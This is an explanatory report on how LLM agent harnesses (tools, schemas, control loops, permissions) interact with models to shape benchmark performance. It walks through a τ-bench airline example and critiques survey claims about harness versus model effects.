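# How models, tools, interfaces and constraints together shape the behaviour of LLM applications

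## The parts of an LLM application and how a request passes through them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM application is a product that contains such a model, such as a chat assistant, a coding tool or an airline's customer-service desk. Early applications mostly answered questions. Many now also change bookings, edit code or make payments, which requires a good deal of ordinary software around the model. When such a product does well or badly, people usually credit or blame the model. Researchers disagree about whether this is right, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each part of the product does.

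### What the model does and what surrounds it

A model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. To train the model, developers adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of writing. They then usually train it further to follow instructions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities*, point out that a model reaches the outside world only through text and cannot operate another program's interface. An intermediary has to interpret the model's text and make the call. Without one, a model can write "your flight is cancelled" without any change to the booking.

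People use the terms for the software around a model loosely, so this section defines them. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as a search engine, a database query or a payment service. The interface is the form in which the model receives tools and their results and must write its calls. A constraint is a limit the application sets on money, time, computing power, network access, permissions or policy. Orchestration is the logic that orders, combines and checks several tool or model calls within one task. The harness, also called the scaffold, is all the software around the model while a task runs, including its tools, interface, constraints and orchestration. An agent is a model plus a harness, working on a task over several steps. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), Anthropic's documentation likewise describes its coding product,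 Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

### One request, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a small simulated airline with 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools. The airline is simple enough that we can follow a request all the way through. The customer below is fictional, but the rules, tool names and error message come from the benchmark.

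Before the customer writes anything, the harness opens the context (the text that the model will continue) with a system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation. Here the system prompt is the airline's whole policy. Under this policy, nobody may change the flights on a basic economy ticket, and a customer may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking it. Before any change to the database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes.

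The harness also supplies the list of tools. Each comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of its name, purpose and arguments. Yao and colleagues print one for the benchmark's other domain, an online shop. Shortened, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "exchange_delivered_order_items",
  "description": "Exchange items in a delivered order ...",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
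    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "item_ids": {"type": "array"},
      "new_item_ids": {"type": "array"},
      "payment_method_id": {"type": "string"}
    }
  }
}
```

The full description also includes instructions for the agent to explain the exchange and ask for confirmation, so a schema contains advice as well as format. The developers of the harness, not the model, decide what the model will read and which tools it will have.

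The customer now asks to move her flight by a day. The harness adds her message to the context and runs the model, which can for the first time either reply in text or call a tool. It replies with a request for her user ID and reservation number, and then writes a call to `get_reservation_details`. The developers could instead have had the harness fetch the reservation and add it to the context before running the model. Zhang and colleagues call that passive tool calling, and call it active when the model decides whether to call the tool.

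The call is still only text, so a parser in the harness has to recognise it and split it into a function name and arguments. Parsing used to fail often. Zhang and colleagues trace how the parsing code in LangChain, a widely used framework for LLM applications, grew from about 80 lines to over a thousand as developers added retries and repairs. Constrained decoding is a neater fix. While the model generates, the software gives zero probability to any token that would break the required format. One core implementation takes around 200 lines. Constrained decoding guarantees that the call is well formed, but the call may still not make sense; for example, the reservation number can be wrong.

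The harness then determines whether the function runs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a proposed call is not yet an action, since the harness may validate it, send it on, reject it or repair it. In this case the database returns the reservation as text, with the flights, the cabin class and the time of booking. The harness controls how much of that text reaches the model, which then interprets what it receives.

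The ticket is basic economy, so the model should refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook, which the policy allows because the customer booked this morning. The tool that changes flights, `update_reservation_flights`, does not check this rule, as the policy warns the agent. If the model calls the tool anyway, the change goes through. A programmer could add the check to the tool in a few lines of code, and the tool would then reject the change even if the model requested it. Whether the agent follows the policy therefore depends on the tool's code as well as on the model.

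Suppose the model gets this right. The customer agrees, and the model calls `cancel_reservation`. It then calls `book_reservation` for the new day, with a payment ID that is not in her profile. The benchmark's tools do check payment IDs, so the call returns "Error: payment not found". The harness passes this error to the model like any other result. The model can look up her profile with `get_user_details`, find the right ID and try again, or it can apologise and give up. The harness also affects this choice through how informative the error message is and whether it lets the model try again.

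The model cancelled the old booking before securing the new one, so the customer has no seat in the meantime. A τ-bench run ends when the customer signals that she has finished or after 30 agent actions, counting both replies and tool calls. The harness sets this limit, which could end the run before the model has secured the new booking.

Afterwards, a separate program grades the run. It compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's replies contained the required information. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can still pass if it acts without asking the customer to confirm. De Macedo calls such grading software an evaluation harness because it runs after the task. "Harness" alone always means the software that runs during the task.

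### Guo and colleagues' six components

Guo and colleagues write the agent as a pair, and then split the harness into six runtime components:

$$A = \langle M, H \rangle, \qquad H = \langle I_{\mathrm{obs}}, C, L, I_{\mathrm{act}}, S, V \rangle$$

*M* is the model and *H* is the harness. *M* can also stand for several models, in which case the harness must select which one acts at each step.

| Component | Job | At the airline desk |
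|---|---|---|
| Observation interface, *I*<sub>obs</sub> | Turns raw signals into something the model can use | The reservation record as text |
| Context manager, *C* | Chooses what enters the context, when and in what form | Policy, tool schemas, conversation so far |
| Control loop, *L* | Runs the steps, the retries and the stopping rule | One reply or call at a time, 30 at most |
| Action interface, *I*<sub>act</sub> | Turns model output into operations | The parser and the functions it triggers |
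| State and artifact store, *S* | Keeps history, plans, logs and files | The record of the conversation |
| Verification and governance, *V* | Checks, limits and repairs what happens | The payment check, and the missing check on basic economy |

The components overlap. A tool schema belongs to the action interface, but its description also takes up room in the context, and the tool's results come back through the observation interface. Adding one tool therefore changes three components, which makes it harder to tell which of them caused a change in the score.

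De Macedo's definition is stricter. To count as an agent harness, software must have a loop, a tool interface, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A loop that only accumulates the whole history would not qualify. The wider sense is more useful for comparing experiments, since some of the harnesses researchers compare are crude.

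Many harnesses now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking LLM applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. With MCP, developers can expose a tool or data source in one common way instead of building a separate connector for each application that uses it.

### Benchmarks and how to read their scores

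Five benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks with a way of grading them, recur in the evidence.

- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one only if its code change passes every hidden test, as set out in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).
- SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor for which Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 longer coding tasks from 41 code repositories, 731 of them public.
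- Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a job such as compiling code or configuring a system; version 2.0 had 89 tasks, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), and the first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74.
- τ-bench is the customer-service test described above, in which a second language model plays the customer, and its successor τ²-bench adds tasks where the customer can call tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains.
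- GAIA, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, asks 466 questions that people find easy but that take web browsing, tools and several steps of reasoning.

Results on the two coding benchmarks need careful interpretation. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, along with signs that some of the benchmark's solutions had appeared in models' training data. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, have since repaired or retired 480 of the 731 public tasks. The best agent solves 99.4% of the 642 that remain, so a better model or harness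 can now raise the top score very little.

The usual score is the success rate, or pass@1, which is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* succeed, its score on that task is *c*/*n*. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For example, if an agent succeeds in three of four attempts at a task, its pass@1 is 75%. Of the six ways to pick two of those attempts, three contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%, while pass@2 is 100% because every pair contains at least one success. In practice, pass^k can be much lower than pass@1. Yao and colleagues' best agent in 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 61.2% on the shop tasks at a single attempt and under 25% when it had to succeed in all eight of eight attempts.

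This report gives differences between scores in percentage points, calculated by subtracting one score from the other. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline policy from the system prompt, GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, a loss of 22.4 percentage points, or about two thirds of its successes.

### The claim and its rivals

Guo and colleagues ask where the bottleneck in an agent's performance lies: in the model, in the harness, or in the coupling between them.

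One view is that performance depends mostly on the model. A better model should then do better under any reasonable harness, and the choice of harness should mainly affect cost. Dan and colleagues report something like this for open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), where changing the harness affected cost more than accuracy. Others hold that performance depends mostly on the harness. They often cite SWE-agent, an early coding agent that, according to Guo and colleagues, scored substantially better on SWE-bench after a redesign of its interface, with the model unchanged. The claim to be tested is that performance depends on the pairing of model and harness, so neither has a fixed value of its own. Guo and colleagues reach this conclusion in their survey, one of several recent ones on harnesses.

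These are claims about size, and a little arithmetic separates them. Write the score of model *m* under harness *h* as

$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

where μ is the overall average, α the average effect of the model, β the average effect of the harness, and γ the interaction effect, the part that belongs to this particular pairing. The three positions amount to bets on α, β and γ.

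In Yao and colleagues' policy test, removing the policy lowered GPT-4o's score by 22.4 points, from 33.2% to 10.8%, but lowered the weaker GPT-3.5's by only 1.2, from 10.8% to 9.6%. The four scores average 16.1%. GPT-4o's average is 5.9 points above that, and so is the two models' average with the policy. Adding both differences to the overall average predicts 27.9% for GPT-4o with the policy. Its actual score was 5.3 points higher, and that gap is the interaction between model and policy. The interaction is almost as large here as the effect of the model or the policy. I would not rely on this example, though, because the airline test has only 50 tasks, both models are long out of date, and GPT-3.5's score was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

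A larger interaction between model and harness can reverse a ranking, so that model A beats model B under one harness and loses to it under another. Average effects alone cannot cause a reversal, so reversals are the clearest evidence that the pairing matters. Many comparisons cannot detect them. A locked-harness test runs every model under a single specified harness, so it cannot separate a model's general strength from its fit with that harness. Separating them requires a factorial test, which runs each of several models under several harnesses on the same tasks.

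## What the surveys claim and how they reached it

In 2026, several groups, including Guo and colleagues, argued that an agent's performance depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model. Some of the others went further and argued that the harness matters more than the model. Earlier surveys hardly discussed the harness and instead covered tools and how models learn to use them.

### From single tool calls to orchestration

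The early surveys dealt with tool learning, or how a model learns to choose and call tools correctly. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin and colleagues, 2023) described a general procedure in which the model breaks an instruction into subtasks, picks a tool for each and adjusts its plan as it goes. Wang and colleagues then defined a tool as any external program that a language model uses. Qu and colleagues covered four stages of tool learning, which *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists as planning, tool selection, tool calling and response generation.

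The four stages fit the airline request well. The model plans when it decides to cancel and rebook. It then selects `cancel_reservation`, calls it with the right reservation number, and responds by telling the customer what it has done. But all four stages describe what the model does. The parser, the payment check and the limit of 30 actions belong to none of them, so a reviewer using this scheme has little reason to ask how much those parts matter.

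Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, compare the methods and trace how one led to the next, sorting them into three paradigms. In the first, developers leave the model as it is and steer it with instructions and examples. In the second, they train it on examples of correct tool use. In the third, they let it practise and reward the attempts that succeed, which can also teach it when not to call a tool. Each later paradigm addresses a weakness in the one before. Prompting is flexible but slow and brittle on long tasks, while fixed examples give a model little practice in recovering from errors. Hu and colleagues' central claim is that the three complement each other and that production systems will probably combine them. They treat the harness mostly as a source of tools and feedback.

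Xu and colleagues think that calling one tool correctly is no longer the main difficulty. On a long task, an agent has to pick a set of tools, work out which calls depend on which, run some of them in parallel and recover when one fails. Calls that change something, such as a booking, are harder still, because two of them running at once can leave the records inconsistent. The survey covers six topics:

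- planning and execution while the task runs
- training
- safety and control
- efficiency
- coping with missing tools or information
- benchmarks

Xu and colleagues write that researchers tend to study these components separately, although deployed systems depend on how they interact. This is close to the claim that performance depends on the pairing of model and harness, but Xu and colleagues offer it as a reason for writing the survey and do not measure the interaction.

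Their formal statement of the problem still has the model at its centre:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R - \lambda C\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *R* for success on the task and *C* for cost, which can include delay, fees, risk and the number of calls. The weight λ sets how much success is worth giving up to reduce cost. In the formula, only θ can change, while the tools, their schemas and the software that runs the calls stay fixed.

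Guo and colleagues write the goal differently. In simplified form:

$$\max_{M,H}\ \mathbb{E}\big[v \cdot P(M,H) \cdot Q(M,H)\big]$$

Here *v* is the value of the task, *P* is the probability that model *M* succeeds at it under harness *H*, and *Q* is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the process, including whether the agent followed the policy and left a record that people can inspect. Cost, delay, risk and reliability each have a fixed limit. In this version, developers can improve the harness as well as the model. The new formula reflects a decision about what to study. It is not evidence that the model and harness interact, because *P*(*M*, *H*) could be the sum of a model effect and a harness effect.

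### The harness surveys

In *Agent Harness for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Meng, Wang and colleagues set out to explain what separates a reliable agent system from a prototype. They reviewed over a hundred papers, technical reports and company blogs, and compared 23 systems (22 in some passages). Their answer is that reliable systems control how the model uses its abilities. They divide that control among six components:

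- an execution loop
- a tool registry
- a context manager
- a state store
- lifecycle hooks, which are points before and after each call where developers can insert a check or a log
- an evaluation interface, which records the run in a form that outside graders can read

Each component guards against a typical failure. For example, a weak execution loop can run forever, and without a state store a crash can wipe out the agent's progress.

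Meng and colleagues also try to define a working loop precisely. They describe it as a labelled transition system, consisting of a list of states (such as waiting for a tool), a list of events (such as an error), and a rule that gives the next state for each combination. If the rule doesn't give a next state after an error, the agent may never reach a proper end. For this reason, they say that ReAct, an early method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, is not a harness. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, list SWE-agent as a harness and describe it as a ReAct-style loop, so the two surveys use the term differently.

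Meng and colleagues found that systems mature enough for production have all six components. This is partly true by definition, because they define a "full-stack" harness as one that implements all six with production-grade reliability. Mature products also tend to have had more money and engineers, which could explain both their reliability and their many features.

It is also unclear how strong their main claim is. The abstract of an earlier version concluded that "the harness, not the model, is the binding constraint" on real-world performance. The latest version puts the harness ahead of the model in one place, where it describes the harness as the primary determinant of whether a capable model becomes a reliable system, but not in another, where it describes the harness as a co-determinant of what the agent can do.

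Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, argue for the harness more consistently. They hold that reliability in production depends less on the model than on the infrastructure around it, and they too call the harness the binding constraint. They rest this on three results in which developers changed only the harness:

- A new format for editing files raised success on coding tasks by up to ten times.
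- LangChain improved an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, by restructuring the system prompt, adding context and making the agent check its own work.
- Meta-Harness, a method that searches automatically for better harnesses, reached 76.4% on the same benchmark.

Li and colleagues contrast these results with the 2 to 4 points that, they say, typically pass for a meaningful advance in models.

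The results show that a better harness can help a lot, but not that the model matters less. A constraint binds if relaxing it would improve the outcome, and several constraints can bind at once. By the same reasoning, someone who kept the harness fixed and swapped in a better model could conclude that the model was driving the outcome. In the leaderboard data that Guo and colleagues collected, moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 under the same harness added 18.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Li and colleagues compare some of the best harness changes with an ordinary model upgrade.

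The Meta-Harness figure is also a score rather than a gain, so measuring the gain requires a comparison. Guo and colleagues list other harnesses for the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. The next best scored 74.7% and the worst scored 58.0%, so Meta-Harness gained between 1.7 and 18.4 points, depending on the comparison.

Li and colleagues also give a more careful version of their thesis: on long tasks, the harness may explain as much of the variation in scores among comparable frontier models as the model does. This may well be true, but it depends heavily on the models being comparable. If they are about equally strong, the choice of model will make little difference to scores, so almost anything else will explain a large share of the variation. Adding a few much weaker models would raise the model's share without any change to the harnesses.

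The other half of their survey is a catalogue of open-source projects. The abstract gives the total as over 170 and the introduction as over 148, while the counts on the *Agent Harness Engineering* project page add up to 138. The catalogue is still growing, which may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues assigned each project to a layer of the harness using its public documentation, and concluded that many projects cover tools but few cover governance or observability (recording and monitoring what agents do). Their own counts of each project's main purpose do not support this, with 12 projects for tool interfaces, 14 for governance and 15 for observability. Including the second layer that some projects cover might change this result. The catalogue shows what developers build and publish, but not which layer most affects performance.

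Guo and colleagues published their survey in June 2026, drawing on papers, benchmarks and engineering reports from 2020 onwards. They describe four phases of agent engineering. Developers first worked on the wording of prompts, then on the information and workflow around each model call, and then on controlling the whole run. In the fourth phase, they train models to do some of what the harness used to do. The phases overlap, and all four continue today. Guo and colleagues are more careful than Li and colleagues about the evidence for the pairing. They say that stronger models raise scores across whole families of harnesses, and that their public comparisons cannot replace a controlled experiment.

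Other reviews are closer to Guo and colleagues than to Li and colleagues. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), the ability to act arises from coupling the model to the environment that organises its work. *Harness Engineering for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a milder claim, that the harness "complements base model capability". So the surveys do not agree on a single thesis. In terms of the earlier equation, some claim that β, the average effect of the harness, is large compared with α, the effect of the model, while others claim that γ, the effect of the particular pairing, is large, and either claim could be true without the other.

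The last major review, Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), is narrower and more practical. It asks how an organisation should evaluate and run coding agents, and draws on 164 scholarly works, 100 records from practitioners, 29 benchmark records and 17 cases from systems that Jarmak operates. It concludes that many failures that look like the model's fault begin elsewhere in the system, and that improving one part often fails to improve the final result. Jarmak attributes this to dependence between the parts. Weak tests let bad work pass, and everything that relies on their results inherits the mistake. Adding more automated judges does not help if experts cannot apply the grading criteria consistently. This is a good argument that the parts of a harness depend on one another, but it does not address whether the best harness depends on the model.

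### Where the surveys draw the lines

The three general harness surveys cover roughly the same ground, but they divide it differently.

| | Meng and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | Six | Seven | Six |
| Progress and files of the task | Own component | Part of lifecycle and orchestration | Own component |
| Permissions and policy | Part of the lifecycle hooks | Own layer, governance | Shared component with verification |
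| Records of what the agent did | Evaluation interface, with some logs in the hooks | Own layer, observability | Mostly in the state store |
| Sandbox (the closed environment where code runs) | A challenge for harnesses, with no component of its own | Own layer, execution environment | Part of verification and governance |

All three surveys also have a component called *V*, but they define it differently. For Meng and colleagues, it records runs so that others can evaluate them later. For Guo and colleagues, it checks the work during the run and enforces permissions. For Li and colleagues, it covers testing and evaluation, while permissions belong elsewhere. If a researcher reported that "improving V" raised a score by ten points, readers of each survey would understand the claim differently.

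Some of the disagreement reflects different purposes. Li and colleagues give governance its own layer because companies usually have separate tools and a separate team for it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) concentrates on code as the medium in which agents reason and act, so it divides the subject into interfaces, mechanisms and the scaling of systems with several agents. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses a more explicit rule, including a component only if it recurs across systems, has a mechanism or a way of failing that can be separated from the others, and could plausibly change capability, safety, cost or how easily people can audit the system. Eight components meet these criteria, including a permission model that sorts actions into those the agent may take freely, those that need approval and those that are forbidden.

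Whether permissions count as part of the harness affects which applications are said to have the same harness. Suppose two airlines use the same model and software, but one lets the agent issue refunds freely and the other requires a person to approve them. On most of these definitions, the airlines have different harnesses. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* also includes the operational configuration along with the software. The textbook-length *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the harness as the code that wraps the model, and its list of the harness's jobs includes prompts, answers, tools, state and skills but not permissions. A reader of that book could reasonably say that the two airlines have the same harness with different settings.

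The more things a survey counts as part of the harness, the more of an agent's behaviour the harness will appear to explain. If permissions count, for example, then blocking the refund tool is a harness change, and it will cut wrongful refunds to zero with any model. This effect is real and useful, but it would be misleading to count it as evidence that clever harness design makes agents more capable.

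### Does the bottleneck move with the task?

Guo and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that the bottleneck, the part of the harness that limits performance, depends on the task. They define it as the component, or small group of components, where failures are concentrated.

They begin with three properties of a task: its length, its environment and how independently the agent works. Length matters most in the shift from short tasks with several steps, such as filling in a form, to long ones, such as changes across a whole code repository. A short task fits in the context, but the plans, failed attempts and partial results of a long one must outlast the context, so much more depends on how the harness stores and retrieves information. Open-ended jobs such as monitoring also need budgets, stopping rules and a way to call for help. Greater independence adds to these demands because the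 harness must catch errors that a human supervisor would otherwise notice.

Guo and colleagues then examine five fields. In coding, they identify checking as the bottleneck. Tests and compilers can check code quickly and automatically, so a harness can have the model write a change, run the tests, and return any failures to the model for another try. Good harnesses therefore organise this cycle and make it easy to undo a bad change.

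On the web, the main difficulties are observing the page and acting on it. The model may receive a page as a screenshot or a long list of elements, and it has to find the relevant button and press it reliably. There is often no equivalent of a test suite to confirm that the agent did what the user wanted. The agent also cannot always undo a mistake, such as a form submitted in error.

In research, managing evidence is the hard part. An agent that reads fifty papers must track which claim came from which paper and how far to trust it, and no program can certify that the final synthesis is right. Guo and colleagues therefore emphasize the context manager, the state store and checks on sources partway through. Without these, they warn, long chains of reasoning can produce a plausible but unsupported account. In medicine, they prioritize human approval and cautious handling of uncertainty. In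 robotics, they prioritize the control loop because a language model reasons too slowly to steer a moving machine, so the harness has to leave fast reactions to simpler controllers.

These recommendations all depend on the quality of feedback. If a program can quickly check whether an output is correct, it is worth building loops around that program. Otherwise, developers have to put more effort into the model's inputs and into review along the way. This sensible advice explains why a harness that works well for coding may be a poor starting point for research.

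This account has some problems as a theory of bottlenecks, though. A bottleneck is normally whatever is in short supply, and feedback is unusually plentiful in coding. Guo and colleagues seem to mean that a coding harness can gain most from checking. In medicine, the same component comes first for nearly the opposite reason, because mistakes are dangerous and hard to detect. The term "bottleneck" therefore covers both an opportunity in coding and a weakness in medicine.

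Their best-known example also counts against their theory. The redesign that helped SWE-agent with coding changed how the model saw files and issued commands. These changes were to observation and action, which the theory treats as the bottleneck on the web. Guo and colleagues do say that the action interface matters in coding too. But if nearly every component can matter in every field, they need to say how much each one matters, and they give no figures.

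Researchers could test the theory by taking one model and a plain harness, improving one component at a time, and repeating this on coding, web and research tasks. If the theory is right, better checking would produce the largest gain in coding and a smaller one on the web, where a better view of the page should help more. Guo and colleagues report no such experiment. They derive the pattern from the nature of the tasks and from examples of systems in each field.

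Even if the pattern held up, it would show that the best harness depends on the task, whereas the pairing claim is that it depends on the model. If every model did best with the same coding harness and the same web harness, the results would fit the bottleneck argument but show no interaction between model and harness.

### How much a survey can establish

A survey can show that an effect exists, collect the explanations people have offered for it and give them a shared vocabulary. To estimate the usual size of the effect, it also needs a fair sample of results, which most of these surveys lack. Guo and colleagues say they prioritised high-impact, verifiable sources. That is reasonable for an overview, but high-impact papers tend to report large effects. A developer who spends a month rebuilding a harness and gains half a point is unlikely to publish the result, so a survey of harness engineering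 will probably miss it.

Some controlled comparisons have shown smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models under three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks and found that success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points. Token use per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. The surveys' headline results alone would probably lead a reader to expect a larger effect on success and a smaller one on token use.

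Many of the sources are preprints, which researchers post before peer review, or reports from companies about their own products. Both are hard to avoid in a field moving this fast, and companies can describe systems that nobody else has access to. But companies also choose which results to publish. For instance, LangChain reported the gain from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for its own agent. Li and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that a small team used coding agents to produce a million lines of code in five months, without writing any by hand. They mention no other team that attempted the same product with a different harness, so readers cannot tell how much the harness contributed.

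The surveys also rely on the same few experiments. Li and colleagues base their thesis on three results, and Meng and colleagues put the same three in their summary figures, where the captions mention five independent studies but name only three. Guo and colleagues cite Meta-Harness as well. Much of the support for the surveys' shared conclusion comes from this small set of results, so finding it in three surveys does not mean that it has been confirmed three times. Li and colleagues also credit the binding-constraint thesis to the practitioner who ran the file-editing test.

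The result of that test was misreported when a later paper cited it. Meng and colleagues state that a change of edit format took xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 from 6.7% to 68.3% on SWE-bench, and in their abstract they claim order-of-magnitude gains in reliability. The percentages are right, but they come from a set of 180 small tasks, not from SWE-bench. In each task the agent had to repair an error planted in a file, usually by reversing the change. The model scored badly at first because it kept failing to write its edits in the required format. Fixing that is worthwhile, but it is a much smaller improvement than making an agent ten times better at resolving real issues in large projects. The test also covered 16 models and three formats, and the weakest models gained most. The headline claim omits this finding, which is the most relevant one because it bears directly on whether the value of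 a harness depends on the model.

Jarmak handles these problems better than the others. Jarmak counts several accounts of the same incident only once, and treats practitioners' stories as weak evidence unless they include a specific measurement. Each claim is graded separately, so one good experiment does not raise the grade of a whole set of recommendations. The grading still depends on one person's judgement, and no outside reader has yet checked it. Jarmak did re-examine 12 items that had looked well supported and lowered the grade of six, because the sources had demonstrated a danger or a related result but not the recommended remedy. The search also has gaps, because Jarmak did not manage to search the ACM, IEEE or Scopus databases, which hold much of the published work on software engineering.

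Jarmak also ranked 52 of the recommended practices by how urgently an organisation should adopt them, and compared the ranking with whether each practice had at least one strong piece of evidence. The correlation was −0.004, which means there was almost no relationship. Jarmak still recommends some practices without strong evidence because a team can check certain safeguards directly. For example, it can check whether the account that runs the live system can also delete the backups, without waiting for a study of how often companies lose data that way.

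## Formal arguments for why the parts should interact

Examples can show that the harness sometimes matters a great deal, but they don't explain why it should. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, try to explain it with control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how systems correct themselves. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who distinguished passive from active tool calling.)

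### The harness as a controller

Zhang and colleagues compare the model to a heater and the harness to a thermostat. A heater on its own runs "open-loop", giving out heat whatever the temperature of the room. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and switching the heater on or off.

At step *t* the agent has a state *s*<sub>t</sub>, which covers the context and any memory that the harness keeps. The harness builds a context *c*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) from the state, and the model π, with parameters θ, produces an action *a*<sub>t</sub>. The environment returns an observation *o*<sub>t</sub>, and the harness works out the next state:

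$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = C_H(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

*C*<sub>H</sub> is the controller that harness *H* provides. Suppose the airline's booking tool returns "payment not found". If the harness leaves that message out of the next context, the model cannot respond to it, because the model retains no information between steps except what the harness includes again. Zhang and colleagues conclude that error recovery and coherence over a long task are properties of the harness. They argue that upgrading the model will reduce mistakes but will not improve the response to them.

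They define three quantities that a harness should control. The first is stability, which means that the agent does not, on average, move away from its goal. If *V*(*s*<sub>t</sub>) is the distance between the current state and the states consistent with the goal, a run is stable when, at every step,

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] \le V(s_t)$$

Context drift is the loss of task-relevant information from the context. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues propose converting the context into numerical vectors and comparing their distribution now, *p*<sub>t</sub>, with the distribution at the start, *p*<sub>0</sub>:

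$$\delta_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_0)$$

*D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem, at step *t*<sub>d</sub>, and the correction reaching the model, at step *t*<sub>c</sub>:

$$\tau = t_c - t_d$$

If the harness takes five steps to pass the payment error to the model, the model may keep telling the customer during those steps that she has a seat.

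The formulas for stability and drift do not quite match the ideas behind them. An agent that cancels the old flight before booking the new one leaves the customer without a seat, so under some measures of distance the run would count as unstable when it is one tool call from success. The drift formula counts any change in the context as drift, including useful changes such as the arrival of the reservation record. Zhang and colleagues treat the three quantities as conceptual tools and have not measured them. They have designed but not yet run a direct test of the control account, in which they would shuffle the retrieved context or slightly alter the numbers in tool results and see whether the agent's output changes disproportionately.

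Other researchers use control theory but give the model a different role. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) treats the model as the "plant", the engineering term for the system being controlled. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, place the AI agent inside the controller, where it can choose tools, switch strategies or even revise its goals. They study physical systems such as vehicles and show that two mechanisms can each be stable alone but unstable together. This is an argument for interaction, although the interacting parts are control mechanisms rather than a model and a harness. An airline agent also chooses its own tools, so calling the harness the controller is a choice of description that gives little evidence about where reliability comes from.

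### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Let *B*(*M*, *H*) be the benchmark score of model *M* under harness *H*. Zhang and colleagues define two variances:

$$HV(M) = \mathrm{Var}_H[B(M,H)], \qquad MV(H) = \mathrm{Var}_M[B(M,H)]$$

The Binding Constraint Thesis holds that harness variance (HV) is "often comparable to or larger than" model variance (MV). HV is how much one model's score varies across harnesses, and MV is how much scores vary across models under one harness. The thesis applies only to frontier models of similar strength on long tasks, which require several steps of tool use, error recovery and context management.

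Zhang and colleagues state the claim more strongly in their conclusion, where they drop the "often" and call the harness the binding constraint on performance in this setting.

The paper names two findings that would count against its thesis. The thesis fails if a factorial test on long tasks, using comparable models, finds that average MV exceeds average HV. Studies that estimate the abilities of models and harnesses separately would also conflict with it if they consistently found less variation among harnesses than among models. Strictly, though, the thesis is about what "often" happens, so it could survive one contrary experiment.

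### Splitting the variance

To see what this test measures, return to the earlier split of a score into a model effect α, a harness effect β and an interaction γ. If every model runs under every harness, the variance of the scores splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \mathrm{Var}(\alpha) + \mathrm{Var}(\beta) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)$$

Here is an invented example with two models and two harnesses:

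| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Average | 55 | 66 | 60.5 |

Each model's average is 0.5 from the overall average of 60.5, so the model component is 0.5² = 0.25. Each harness's average is 5.5 from the overall average, so the harness component is 5.5² = 30.25. If these effects only added, model A would score 60.5 − 0.5 − 5.5 = 54.5 under harness 1. It actually scores 50, so the interaction is −4.5. The other three scores also differ from their predicted values by 4.5, so the interaction component is 4.5² = 20.25. The three components add up to 50.75, the variance of the four scores.

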